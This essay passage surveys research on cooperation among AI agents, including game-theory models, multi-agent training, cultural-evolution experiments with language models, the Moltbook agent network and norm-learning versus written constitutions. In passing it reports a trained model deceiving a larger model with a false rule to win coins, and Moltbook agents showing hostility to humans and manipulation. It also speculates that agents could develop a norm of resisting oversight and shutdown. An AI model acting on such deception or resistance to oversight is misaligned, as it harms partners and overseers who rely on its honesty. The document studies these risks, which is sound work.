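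Lie detection might not help either. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people evolved to deceive themselves because it makes them better at deceiving others. In one survey, 94 per cent of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field. An AI that sincerely but mistakenly believed its plans were good for us could pass even a perfect lie detector test.

Evolved cooperators also favour their own group and punish its rivals. Hendrycks suggests that an AI built in the 1960s would have absorbed the racist, sexist and anti-gay views of the time, and that one built today would absorb faults we haven't noticed yet. The philosophers Michael Dale and Bradford Saad conclude from humanity's moral record, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. But that record includes the abolition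 of slavery as well as slavery itself, so the danger depends a great deal on which human preferences an AI acquires.

The best reply is that evolution also produced remedies for these faults. In Boehm's account, conscience evolved because it kept people from doing things that would get them punished. Yet people return money that nobody has missed, so a mechanism that evolved under the threat of punishment can work when that threat is absent. Designers could copy conscience and leave out spite, as Byrnes would. Hendrycks himself favours an artificial conscience, a separate component that blocks an AI's harmful actions, though he expects competition to pressure developers and AIs to get around it.

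Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that copying the right drives would be enough. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they argue that the movement against slavery owed much to the Christian belief that God made all people equal, so moral progress depended on a particular history as well as a particular kind of brain. A language model does learn from the written record of that history, but the record includes the slaveholders' arguments as well as the abolitionists', and knowing both doesn't determine which the model will act on.

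### Seven questions of fact

Some of this dispute is about what people should value, but much of it depends on questions that experiments, mathematical models and market evidence can help answer.

| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| Can AI training reproduce the conditions that made cooperation pay? | Softmax's programme depends on it. Hendrycks expects those conditions to hold among AIs but not between AIs and people. |
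| Can norms that emerge in simulated societies replace values that people specify? | Softmax hopes so. Those who would build in social emotions want designers to choose the values. |
| Does deliberation erode cooperation? | Soares fears that reflection will remove an AI's kindness, while Berg hopes that self-criticism will improve it. |
| Does reciprocity survive a large gap in power? | If it doesn't, people will need AI that helps them without expecting anything back. |
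| Do AI agents cooperate with one another at humans' expense? | Hendrycks predicts that they will. Softmax hopes their groups will come to include people. |
| Does selection for reputation produce honesty or manipulation? | Breeding AI for good behaviour is safe only if AI can't do just as well by appearing to behave. |
| Do users reward trustworthy AI? | Boudry and Friederich expect customers to favour safe systems. Hendrycks thinks AI that only seems useful could spread as well. |

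## Whether AI training can reproduce the conditions that made cooperation pay

Natural selection could favour helping among our ancestors because of how they lived. They were recognisable for life, met the same people repeatedly, remembered who had cheated them and told others. They could band together against a bully, and could often leave a bad partner for a better one. Ordinary AI training has almost none of these conditions. A language model usually learns in episodes, which are separate attempts at a task. After each episode the environment resets, and the model keeps only the changes the training algorithm has made to its weights.

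| Condition | Why cooperation needed it | Ordinary training of a language model | What researchers have added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting identity | A cheat can't escape its record | Many copies run at once, and none has a name | Names that last for a game |
| Repeated meetings | A partner can return help later | Each episode stands alone | Games of many rounds |
| Memory | Players can refuse those who cheated them | Ends with the episode | A record of earlier moves |
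| Reliable gossip | Strangers know how a player has behaved | There is usually nobody to gossip with | A public record that is nearly always accurate |
| Rough equality | A victim can hit back | The developer holds all the power | Players with the same moves and payoffs |
| Freedom to leave | Cheats lose their partners | Neither side can leave | A choice of partner, mostly for small, simple agents |

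The more informative experiments reward each agent only for its own results and change its surroundings. Developers control the reward, so they could reward helping directly, but the agent's cooperation would then not show whether its surroundings favor cooperation.

### What programs can do that people can't

AI systems also have advantages that our ancestors lacked. In *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks what an agent should do if others could read its code, or if it knew it was facing a copy of itself. His example is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, they get 2 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing.

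Suppose each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. One possible program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both get 2. A player who submits anything else against it faces defection and gets at most 1. Cooperation is then stable without repetition, memory or reputation, but if the two programs differ by even one character, both defect. Caspar Oesterheld found a more robust program, which cooperates with a small fixed probability and otherwise simulates how the other program would play against it and makes the same move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually stops at one that cooperates, and all the others copy it. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program defects nearly every time.

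Two exact copies that always choose alike can only get 2 each by cooperating or 1 each by defecting. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of its copy's choice will therefore cooperate, while one that considers only what its choice causes will defect, because it can't change what the copy does.

These methods could make AI systems better at cooperating with one another than people are. They help much less with cooperation between AI systems and people, because a person has no source code to share and isn't a copy of any other agent.

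Conitzer also gives an example in which shared goals are not enough for cooperation. Two agents each supply half of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 100, in steps of ten. The service is only as good as its worse half. Both agents care mostly about the service, but each gains slightly by supplying the lower quality. At 100 each, both get 111. If one drops to 90, it gets 112 and the other gets 90. Each then has a reason to go just below the other, until both supply 0 and get 11. So even if training gave AI systems cooperative values, their incentives would still matter.

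### Learning agents with partners, reputations and punishments

Researchers first added the missing conditions to the training of small agents that learned simple games from scratch. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) rewarded each agent only for its own score in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When they paired agents at random, all of the agents learned to defect. In another version, each agent chose its partner every round after seeing every candidate's last move, and the chosen agent could not refuse.

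The agents still began by defecting. After about 2,500 episodes, they had become good at finding and exploiting partners who had just cooperated. But agents that cooperated were chosen more often and so had more chances to earn. From about 5,000 episodes, agents learned to retaliate against exploiters, and by about 15,000 most were playing something close to tit-for-tat. The experiment did not test whether an agent judged only on its last move could cooperate once to attract a partner and then cheat it.

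Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, have since worked out mathematically when partner choice helps. In their model each agent cooperates with some probability, and two agents stay together only if both have just cooperated. The game is the donation game with c added to every payoff. Over two rounds, the pressure to stop cooperating amounts to 2c. Cooperating in the first round also lets an agent keep a partner who cooperated, and such a partner is likely to be better than the next one. The value of this turns out to be b times the variance of the population's cooperation rates, a standard measure of how much they differ. Learning therefore increases cooperation only if

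b × variance > 2c

If all agents cooperate equally often, the variance is zero. A new partner is then as good as the old one, so agents gain nothing by keeping a partner, and cooperation declines. If half the agents cooperate 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent, the variance is 0.16 and b must be more than 12.5 times c. The variance can't exceed one quarter, so with two rounds b must always be more than eight times c. Russell and colleagues mention only that b must exceed 4c, which is necessary but not sufficient. Longer episodes reduce the required ratio of b to c. A rule that always keeps pairs together, or always separates them, leads to defection.

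Partner choice depends on differences between agents, and these are missing when a developer trains an AI only against identical copies of itself. The evolutionary model also predicts that partner choice will not produce full cooperation, because agents become more alike as they all learn to cooperate.

Reputation turned out to be harder for learning agents to use than theory had suggested. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, gave ten agents a norm that works very well in evolutionary models, under which anyone who helps the good or refuses to help the bad counts as good. When help is worth five times as much to the recipient as the helper gives up, models in which players copy their more successful neighbours predict about 70 per cent cooperation. The learning agents cooperated hardly more than they did under a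 useless norm, and even when the ratio was ten they reached only about 40 per cent. A good reputation is worth nothing while everyone else ignores reputations, and the agents never got past that stage on their own. The designers fixed this by planting some agents that already used reputations well, and also by giving every agent extra reward for how well its strategy would do against itself.

Reputation also needs players who can recognise one another. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) tested this in the game with an apple orchard and a polluted river, using 120 agents with a built-in dislike of contributing less than their group's average. The agents cleaned more of the river when players could tell one another apart than when everyone was anonymous, and so did 120 human players. In both cases,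 identifiable players tended to take turns cleaning. The agents resembled people here, but this falls short of robust prosociality because they did less when others could not see who was doing the work.

Punishment exposed a larger difference between learning agents and people. Evolution gave people a taste for punishing cheats, but the agents in one study learned to do it only when it was profitable. In the public goods experiment by Fehr and Gächter, most players paid to punish freeloaders and got nothing back. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) gave groups of five learning agents the same opportunity. The punisher lost 10 points and its target lost 3. In one version, an agent that punished a defector got 7 points back and gained in reputation, which in some groups could attract better partners. No group learned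 to punish or to cooperate. When the repayment rose to 12 points, so that punishing defectors brought a net gain, every group learned to cooperate. Even then, agents that could punish their own partners also punished cooperators early on.

### Cultural evolution among language models

Language models start with a lot of knowledge about reputation and fairness, so they might do better. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested this with societies of 12 agents, all running on the same model. Each agent began with 10 units of a resource and wrote itself a strategy. In each of 12 rounds, the researchers paired the agents and made one of each pair the donor. The donor could give up any share of its resources, and the recipient received twice that amount. Roles alternated each round, and no two agents met twice, so no agent could repay a donor directly.

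A donor saw how much the recipient had given in its previous turn, how much the recipient's partner in that turn had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. After the last round, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote modified versions, and replaced the other half. Vallinder and Hughes ran this process for ten generations, five times with each of three models.

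Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous and much richer over the generations. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved little, and GPT-4o's donations shrank in all five runs. A typical first-generation Claude agent planned to give 40 per cent of its resources in its first donation. A tenth-generation agent started with 62 per cent. It then based its gifts on a weighted average of the donations it could see, and cut them for anyone who had recently given less than 24 per cent. The first donation of a typical GPT-4o agent fell from 20 per cent to 6 per cent.

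Results also varied between runs of the same model. Claude societies developed cooperation in only three of five runs. The first generation gave an average of 50, 53 and 54 per cent in those three runs, and 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society won't develop cooperation if its initial generosity is below some threshold. The figures fit this idea, but five runs are too few to establish it.

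The researchers then let donors pay to destroy twice that amount of a recipient's wealth. Claude societies, which hardly ever used this power, became richer still. Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters and made their societies much poorer. Reliable gossip also mattered here, as the theory predicts. When donors could see only one step into the past instead of three, cooperation grew less among Claude agents, and Gemini's small gains disappeared.

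Something besides selection probably contributed to the increase. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had just read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. This suggests that each model's earlier training also affected how generous it tended to be, though Vallinder and Hughes did not test that separately.

The researchers told the agents to finish with as many units as possible. The agents' written strategies evolved over the generations, but the researchers never changed any model's weights. Without its strategy, a tenth-generation agent would be the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a first-generation one. The study therefore shows that language models can develop norms of reciprocity, but it doesn't show that they came to care about their partners.

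More recent models need such norms, or something like them, to cooperate at all. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas and found that they always defected in single-round games. It then tested four remedies: repetition, a public record of past play, contracts and mediators.

Under a contract, players agree on payments that depend on their actions. In Conitzer's prisoner's dilemma, they might agree that a lone defector pays its victim 2. A player then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. A mediator plays for anyone who hands it the decision, and could be set to cooperate only if both players hand it over. Contracts and mediators worked best, while repetition worked much less well when the models faced a variety of partners. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated selection for high payoffs, cooperation under the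 four remedies rose, so these arrangements can survive competition. But the models justified most of their choices at least partly by self-interest. They cooperated because somebody had changed the game, and a contract of this kind protects only those who can get others to sign it.

### Training language models in social dilemmas

Reinforcement learning does change a model's weights, and in social dilemmas it has often taught models to defect. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in three games, rewarding each player for its own score. All three families ended up playing greedily in every game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the models started out more cooperative and became greedy as they trained.

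One of the games, Trust-and-Split, shows the loss clearly. Two players divide ten coins. Each holds a private rock, paper or scissors card, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning card and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. They average 50 points each if all the coins always go to the player with the winning card, but 27.5 if both demand everything, because the game then splits the coins equally. The trained models told the truth about their cards and then demanded everything.

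During this training the same network played both sides, so each player was paired with an exact copy of itself. The kinship rule would favour helping such a partner, but standard reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that raised a player's own score, and it treats the other player as part of the environment. Identical AI systems may therefore never learn to help one another as the cells of a body do.

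Piche and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model whose weights they left unchanged. The small model learned to exploit the larger one, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B, running with little reasoning, accepted this claim.

A method called Advantage Alignment gave better results. It also strengthens moves that benefit an agent's partner when recent play has gone well for the agent, and weakens them when play has gone badly. This rewards something like tit-for-tat. The table compares Advantage Alignment with the standard method and with a third that rewards each player for the pair's total score. It shows each row player's average points per round against each partner in Trust-and-Split.

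| Player's training | Against own-score partner | Against pair's-total partner | Against Advantage Alignment partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| Pair's total | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

Models trained to maximize the pair's total reward did almost perfectly with one another and very badly against greedy partners. Models trained with Advantage Alignment lost little to greedy partners, and a new model trained to beat them learned to cooperate instead. The method is not yet dependable, since two of eight training runs produced greedy models and all three attempts with a model from another family, Olmo 3, ended in malformed output. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), one trained model led another from mutual defection to cooperation in every run, but only after the researchers changed the first model's payoffs so that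 mutual cooperation was its best outcome.

Training with varied partners may help AI learn to cooperate, as the mathematics of partner choice suggests. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small networks, far simpler than language models, on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against simple players with randomly chosen fixed strategies. Although the learners were rewarded only for their own scores, they learned to cooperate. They learned to defect if they trained only with each other, or if the researchers told them in advance which kind of partner they faced.

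Facing unknown partners taught the learners to work out each partner's strategy during the game and adapt to it. An agent that adapts is open to extortion, because a partner can play so that the agent's best response is to cooperate while the partner takes the larger share. When two learners tried to extort each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, so the reason they cooperated had little to do with kindness. In one of Piche and colleagues' games, Advantage Alignment similarly failed unless models also played against older versions of themselves.

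### Spreading cooperation by persuasion

A few cooperative agents might pass their habits on to the rest of their group. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, tested this in a game between two teams of five agents, in which each team debates and then votes on whether to cooperate. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B to imitate persuasive arguments for cooperation written by a much larger model, Kimi-K2, after filtering out any examples that recommended retaliation. Placing one of these "seed" agents in a team with four ordinary Qwen models raised the team's cooperation rate from 24.8 to 62.2 per cent.

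Most of the increase came from the seed's arguments, since the rate was only 38 per cent when the seed could state its vote but not its reasons. Teams with three seeds cooperated all the time, and they still cooperated 82.5 per cent of the time after ordinary models replaced the seeds. But those models could see the results of earlier rounds, so they may have been continuing a successful pattern instead of acting on a principle they had adopted. A seed trained to argue for defection had the opposite effect, cutting cooperation among Llama models from 62 to 13 per cent.

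The training carried over to Sugarscape, a simulated world where 100 agents must trade sugar and spice to survive. Hsing and colleagues told all the agents to be exploitative. Agents with the seed's training completed 91.5 per cent of their trades, against 21.6 per cent for ordinary agents, and 85 per cent of them avoided starvation, against 13 per cent. This is strong evidence that the habit persists in a new setting, even when agents are told to exploit each other. However, every agent in the successful population had been trained. When trained agents made up 20 or 40 per cent of a population of neutral ones, trade between the neutral agents did not improve. Even at 50 per cent, the success rate of those trades rose only from 34.8 to 38.2 per cent. Spreading a habit is evidently much harder when agents meet in pairs than when one agent can address a whole team.

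The seed learned its cooperative habits by imitating a teacher whose values the researchers had chosen, not through repeated dealings or reputation. The study is therefore stronger evidence for copying good behaviour and letting it spread than for recreating social evolution.

### When more cooperation leaves everyone poorer

Developers who train for cooperation also have to decide what to measure. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (Han, Duong and Perc, 2024) compared how often players cooperated with how much they earned after paying for the incentives that kept them cooperating. In the paper's evolutionary model, punishing defectors usually produced more cooperation than rewarding cooperators, but it usually left the population poorer.

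Punishment can deter defection more strongly than reward and still waste much of what players could have earned. The game here is the donation game, in which helping costs the helper 1 and gives the other player 2. If punishing or rewarding someone costs 1 and changes their payoff by 3, a punisher who helps a defector and then punishes it ends up with −2 and the defector with −1, so both do worse than if they had ignored each other. Two punishers who meet have nobody to punish and earn 1 each, while two players who reward each other earn 3 each.

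Full cooperation may not maximise social welfare, even when an institution funds the rewards. If the institution loses 30 per cent of what it spends, it must spend about 1.7 to give a cooperator a reward worth 1.2, so society loses about 0.5 on each reward. Larger rewards attract more cooperators but increase the loss on every reward, including those given to people who would have cooperated for less. In Han and colleagues' model, welfare at this level of loss was highest with rewards of about 1.2, when only half the population cooperated. For an institution that punished efficiently, welfare was highest when about 80 per cent cooperated.

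Among learning agents, too, more cooperation can come with lower earnings. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiments, agents cooperated more when bystanders could punish defectors than when only the defectors' partners could, but they earned less. A developer who selected AI systems for their rate of cooperation could therefore choose the group that earns less overall. Total payoff is a better measure, provided it includes everyone affected. In most of these games, it includes only the players, none of whom are human.

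### Partners who cannot repay

Researchers can now reproduce several of the old conditions quite well, including repeated meetings, memory and a public record more accurate than any village had. They can easily give agents a lasting identity within a game, but this is much harder outside it, where anyone can start a fresh copy under a new name. Partner choice has worked in small agents but has been tested little in training language models. Researchers usually create rough equality by giving all the players the same moves and payoffs, which nobody can do for people and a much more capable AI.

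Agents mostly learn reciprocity under these conditions, which protects those who can reciprocate. The closest these experiments come to a helpless partner is one that always cooperates. In another of Piche and colleagues' games, models trained with Advantage Alignment earned about 110 points each when they divided hats, books and balls with one another. With partners that always cooperated, they earned 134 and their partners earned 103. They had learned to be fair to partners who would punish unfairness, and took more from those who would not. The agents that Weis and colleagues trained learned to cooperate under pressure from each other, and a person with no way to apply pressure could not have taught them to do so.

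Two kinds of training produced agents that help without demanding a return. One rewarded the pair's total score, and the other had agents imitate arguments that left out retaliation. In both cases the designers supplied the concern for others. They could also add a partner who can never repay or retaliate, but an agent rewarded only for its own score would learn to ignore that partner.

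## Whether norms that emerge in simulated societies can replace specified values

Developers who give an AI concern for others have to decide what that concern should cover, and people disagree about that. Some researchers would let agents learn norms in a simulated society, from what others there approve and disapprove of, rather than write the values down. The agents would then apply those norms when dealing with people.

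Ruibo Liu and colleagues tried an early version of this in 2023. Language models in a simulated society answered questions, received ratings and criticism from their neighbours, and revised their answers. The researchers then trained a model on these exchanges. The neighbours' judgements replaced human ratings, but the neighbours were also language models, which had already learned from human text what people tend to approve of.

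### Morality as learned convention

The fullest theory of learned norms comes from Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent, and a sanction as any word or act that conveys approval or disapproval, such as a frown or a fine. A norm exists when a whole community has a convention about what to sanction. Littering, for example, violates a norm if the community conventionally scolds people who litter. People can state some norms as rules but follow others, such as how close to stand in conversation, without being able to state the rule exactly.

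On this account, there is no single set of human values for AI to match. For example, a joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be out of place in a kindergarten. In a follow-up, *Societal and technological progress* (2025), Leibo and colleagues reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on one ethics. They think courts, legislatures and habits of compromise let societies survive deep disagreement. They therefore want AI systems that take account of their context, can be customized by communities, keep adapting, and are governed by many overlapping authorities instead of one.

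In practice, a developer would supply a general model with basic safeguards, and each community would adapt its own copy. The copy would keep learning from its users' praise and complaints, and from records of what moderators had punished.

These users and moderators are people. Leibo and colleagues also consider societies made up only of machines, but they warn that norms evolving there could drift dangerously away from human values if people had no way to sanction the machines. Their theory is a good argument for learning norms from human communities, but it gives little support to learning them in a simulation without humans.

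A different theory, morality as cooperation, gives more support. It holds that moral rules are solutions to problems of living together, so societies that face the same problems should arrive at similar rules. Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues tested the theory in 60 societies and list seven kinds of behaviour that it treats as moral. *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as follows: helping kin, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing resources fairly and respecting property. If the theory is right, AI agents that had to live together might rediscover much of human morality, and researchers could observe the process.

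But none of the seven rules protects outsiders. AI agents could follow all of them among themselves and still treat humans as outsiders. Teaching an AI to defer to superiors is also questionable, because it may come to regard itself as the superior.

The two theories also differ over how much of morality is arbitrary. Leibo and colleagues argue that people can't easily tell which of their own rules matter for cooperation, because others punish them for breaking either kind. In an experiment by Raphael Köster and colleagues (2022), an arbitrary rule was useful. Learning agents gathered berries, including a poisonous kind whose effects were delayed. The agents learned to avoid it better when eating it was taboo and others punished anyone who did. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry improved the group's results further, because it gave the agents more practice at enforcing rules. The researchers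 chose both taboos, so the experiment shows how agents can learn to uphold norms but not how they would find good ones. It also suggests that an AI trained in such a society could go on enforcing pointless rules after training, as firmly as useful ones.

### Conventions among language models

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether groups of language models can settle on a convention by themselves. Each group had 24 copies of one model. The researchers repeatedly paired the copies at random and had each pick one of ten letters. Both copies gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy could see its last five games, but nobody told it that it belonged to a group.

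Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and groups of each of two Llama 3 models all agreed on a single letter by about the fifteenth round, while groups of the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups as large as 200 agents also reached agreement. The convention was emergent because no agent was trying to produce one for the whole group.

Groups also developed biases that their members lacked at the start. New Llama 3.1 agents choosing between the letters Q and M chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. Agents nearly always repeated a choice that had just succeeded and switched after one that had failed. But an agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. By the third game, agents were choosing M 56 per cent of the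 time. The more often they met others who chose M, the more they chose it themselves, so M was more likely to become the convention. A developer who tested only single agents' first choices would have missed this bias.

Nobody gives anything up by agreeing on a letter, but most moral norms require a sacrifice from someone. Cooperation emerged much less reliably in Vallinder and Hughes's experiments, where helping required a sacrifice. The letter game is therefore much better evidence that language models can coordinate than that they can develop a morality.

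Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that it shows even that much. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled anything in social science. Most models identified it as a coordination game and correctly answered that the best move after a success was to repeat it. Many also predicted that the players would converge. The models may have been reproducing research described in their training data.

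In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the models' answers assumed a single partner. In a group, different pairs first succeed with different letters, so the group would never agree if every agent kept using the letter that first succeeded, as those answers recommended. Knowledge of the game also can't explain why some Llama 3.1 groups switched from a letter they had all been using to another, or why different models favoured different letters.

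This is a convincing defence of the experiment, because there is no textbook rule that M should beat Q. But it wouldn't work for a similar experiment on fairness, because models' training data contains a great deal about that subject. Flint Ashery and colleagues mention informal tests with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Most models' explanations of their choices cited existing research as the basis.

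### Simulated moral evolution

Zhou and colleagues put language models into a more lifelike society of hunter-gatherers. Agents could gather plants, hunt together, share food, talk, rob, fight and have children. Each run began with eight agents, two of each moral type. Universal agents helped everyone, reciprocal agents helped those who helped in return, kin-focused agents helped only relatives, and selfish agents helped nobody. The table gives the number of runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps, and more than one type could survive in a run.

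| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, moral types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All settings | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

The most interesting result is that universal agents succeeded when agents couldn't see each other's types. Reciprocal agents sometimes mistook a helpful neighbour for a selfish one and lost a partner. Universal agents didn't need to judge anyone, and their behaviour was hard to misread. When food was scarce, selfish agents attacked one another as rivals, which Zhou and colleagues call self-purging.

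With four runs in most settings, a difference of one or two survivals is weak evidence. The rules also put selfish agents at a disadvantage. Children were born weak and usually needed food from their parents, but the researchers defined selfish agents as having children without caring for them. A selfish agent that fed its children might have done much better.

The agents didn't learn their morality in this society either. The researchers assigned each agent a moral type in a written prompt, and children inherited it unchanged. The simulation therefore tested four sets of specified values against one another, which is useful but doesn't replace specifying values.

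### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and provides evidence from outside the laboratory. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected about a month of activity by 148,000 agents. They grouped similar posts within each of 189 communities and had a language model judge whether each group followed a clear norm. The model found at least one such norm in 130 communities.

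Agents also objected to bad behaviour. On February 9, posts for a token-trading scheme made up 96 per cent of everything on the site. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the scheme in communities unrelated to trading, and 305 of them were complaints. One agent protested that there were "zero actual conversations".

Complaints are sanctions in Leibo's sense, but they can uphold a norm only if others respond to them. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* that agents on Moltbook mostly ignored feedback and did not adapt to the agents they dealt with. An agent's writing seemed to depend on its underlying model or initial instructions. Feng and colleagues report that agents, especially popular ones, posted more after their most upvoted post than before it, and take this as a response to reward. But the same pattern would appear if an agent's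 most popular post happened to come early.

Other figures from the same dataset support Li and colleagues. Nearly two-thirds of posts received no comments, and only 2.9 per cent of the commenting between pairs of agents was mutual. About 30 per cent of posts had titles that appeared at least three times. Many of the apparent norms may therefore be habits the agents brought with them, since agents running on the same model with similar instructions will write similar posts without influencing one another.

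Human involvement makes Moltbook even harder to interpret. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) mentions continuing disputes over whether accounts really belong to agents and how much people take part. Findings about the agents' behavior also differ widely. According to the review in *Form Without Function* (2026), one study of 39,026 posts found few toxic replies, while another, of 19,802 posts, found widespread hostility to humans, coordinated bot networks and attempts at manipulation. If agents produced that hostility by themselves, it is a warning about what agents can learn in unsupervised societies, but if people prompted it, Moltbook is poor evidence about emergent norms of any kind.

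### Bad norms and committed minorities

Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that a society can uphold a bad norm for centuries, and give slavery as an example. A shared sense of what is appropriate can also get useful work done but distribute it unfairly. They cite research showing that women volunteer for thankless office tasks more often than men, and that coworkers ask them to more often.

They deny that their theory implies that all norms are equally good. In the 2025 follow-up, they argue that although norms differ between communities, researchers can study and improve how communities learn, adapt and settle conflicts. They would also defend some widely held principles, such as the condemnation of war crimes, as practical protections for people who have to live together.

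This is a reasonable answer for human societies, where those who suffer under a norm can protest, vote or go to court. In a simulated society, the people its norms will eventually affect are absent. The agents could settle peacefully on a norm of ignoring human interests, and none of them would have a reason to complain.

A few determined members can also change a norm. In earlier experiments with people, a group that stuck to a new convention could convert everyone else once it reached about 25 per cent of the population. When Flint Ashery and colleagues repeated this with language models, the share required ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group was already using. An attacker who knew a model's biases might therefore need very few agents to change a group's convention.

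Something similar happened in 2016 to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its users, when a group of them taught it to post offensive messages. Leibo and colleagues suggest checking whether users are trustworthy sources, testing systems against coordinated attacks, and waiting to use newly learned norms until they pass safety checks. They also want feedback systems that grow stronger when someone tries to manipulate them, but don't explain how to build one.

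Delays and checks would help, but they also make bad norms harder to correct, because reformers usually start as a committed minority too. Opponents of slavery were once a small group trying to overturn a stable convention. A filter that stops the people who corrupted Tay but lets abolitionists through needs a standard for telling good changes from bad ones. The simulated society's norms can't supply that standard, because the standard is used to evaluate them, so someone has to specify at least part of it.

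### Written values under the same tests

Anthropic trains its model Claude using a published constitution that describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have. In the original method, Constitutional AI, developers write principles in ordinary language, a model evaluates answers against them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights based on those evaluations. Written values have the same three problems as emergent ones, but in different forms.

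| Problem | Norms from a simulated society | A written constitution |
|---|---|---|
| A stable norm may be bad | Nobody may notice it until the AI acts on it | The authors may be wrong, but anyone can read the text and object |
| A minority may control the norms | A few agents may tip the whole group | A few authors decide, but outsiders know who they are |
| Norms may come from training text | The society may return what its members have already read | The model interprets the words through what it has read |

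A constitution's main advantage is that people can inspect and correct it. Critics can quote a sentence they dislike and ask the company to change it, whereas a norm that arose over a million simulated conversations may not be written down anywhere. But a good document doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a model can understand values without acting on them.

On the second problem, written values are more secure but not more democratic. Users can't change a constitution by flooding the model with messages, the way they changed Tay's behavior. But a handful of employees at one company make choices that affect millions of people who never agreed to them. Leibo and colleagues would want communities to have more say, which is a fair criticism of a constitution that one company writes alone.

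Both simulated norms and specified values depend on the training text, but people who specify values can deliberately depart from it. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine human oversight of AI. Human societies have had no reason to develop a norm for beings that people can copy, retrain and switch off, so a simulation that reproduced human morality perfectly would not include one. If simulated agents did develop new norms for such beings, they might develop a norm of resisting oversight, because agents that want to finish their tasks have a reason to help each other stay switched on.

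Written rules are weaker on detail. "Don't insult users" is easy to write, but no list could cover every word that offends one group and is a friendly joke in another. Leibo and colleagues expect the best systems to combine written rules with norms learned from feedback, and they regard Constitutional AI as a step in that direction. Combining the two seems better than relying on either alone, provided most of the feedback comes from people and the written rules take priority when they conflict with the learned norms.

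Simulated societies would still be useful for testing the result. The agents that came to favour M had shown no preference when the researchers tested them one at a time. Similarly, a single copy of a model might follow its constitution while a group of copies drifted away from it. Before release, developers could run thousands of such groups, plant a few agents that push for a harmful norm, and measure how many it takes to get the rest to adopt it.

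## Whether deliberation erodes cooperation in people and in language models

A model that follows its constitution when it answers quickly might reason its way out of a generous choice when it has time to think. Soares fears this kind of reflection, while Berg welcomes it. Experiments have so far tested the narrower question of whether people and language models cooperate less when they think longer about a single choice.

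### Quick and slow decisions in people

In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people who decide faster are more generous. Their volunteers played a public goods game in groups of four, and the experimenters doubled all contributions. Some players had to decide quickly, while others had more time and were encouraged to reflect. Those who decided within ten seconds gave an average of 67 per cent of their money, and slower players gave 53 per cent, according to Medical Xpress (2012).

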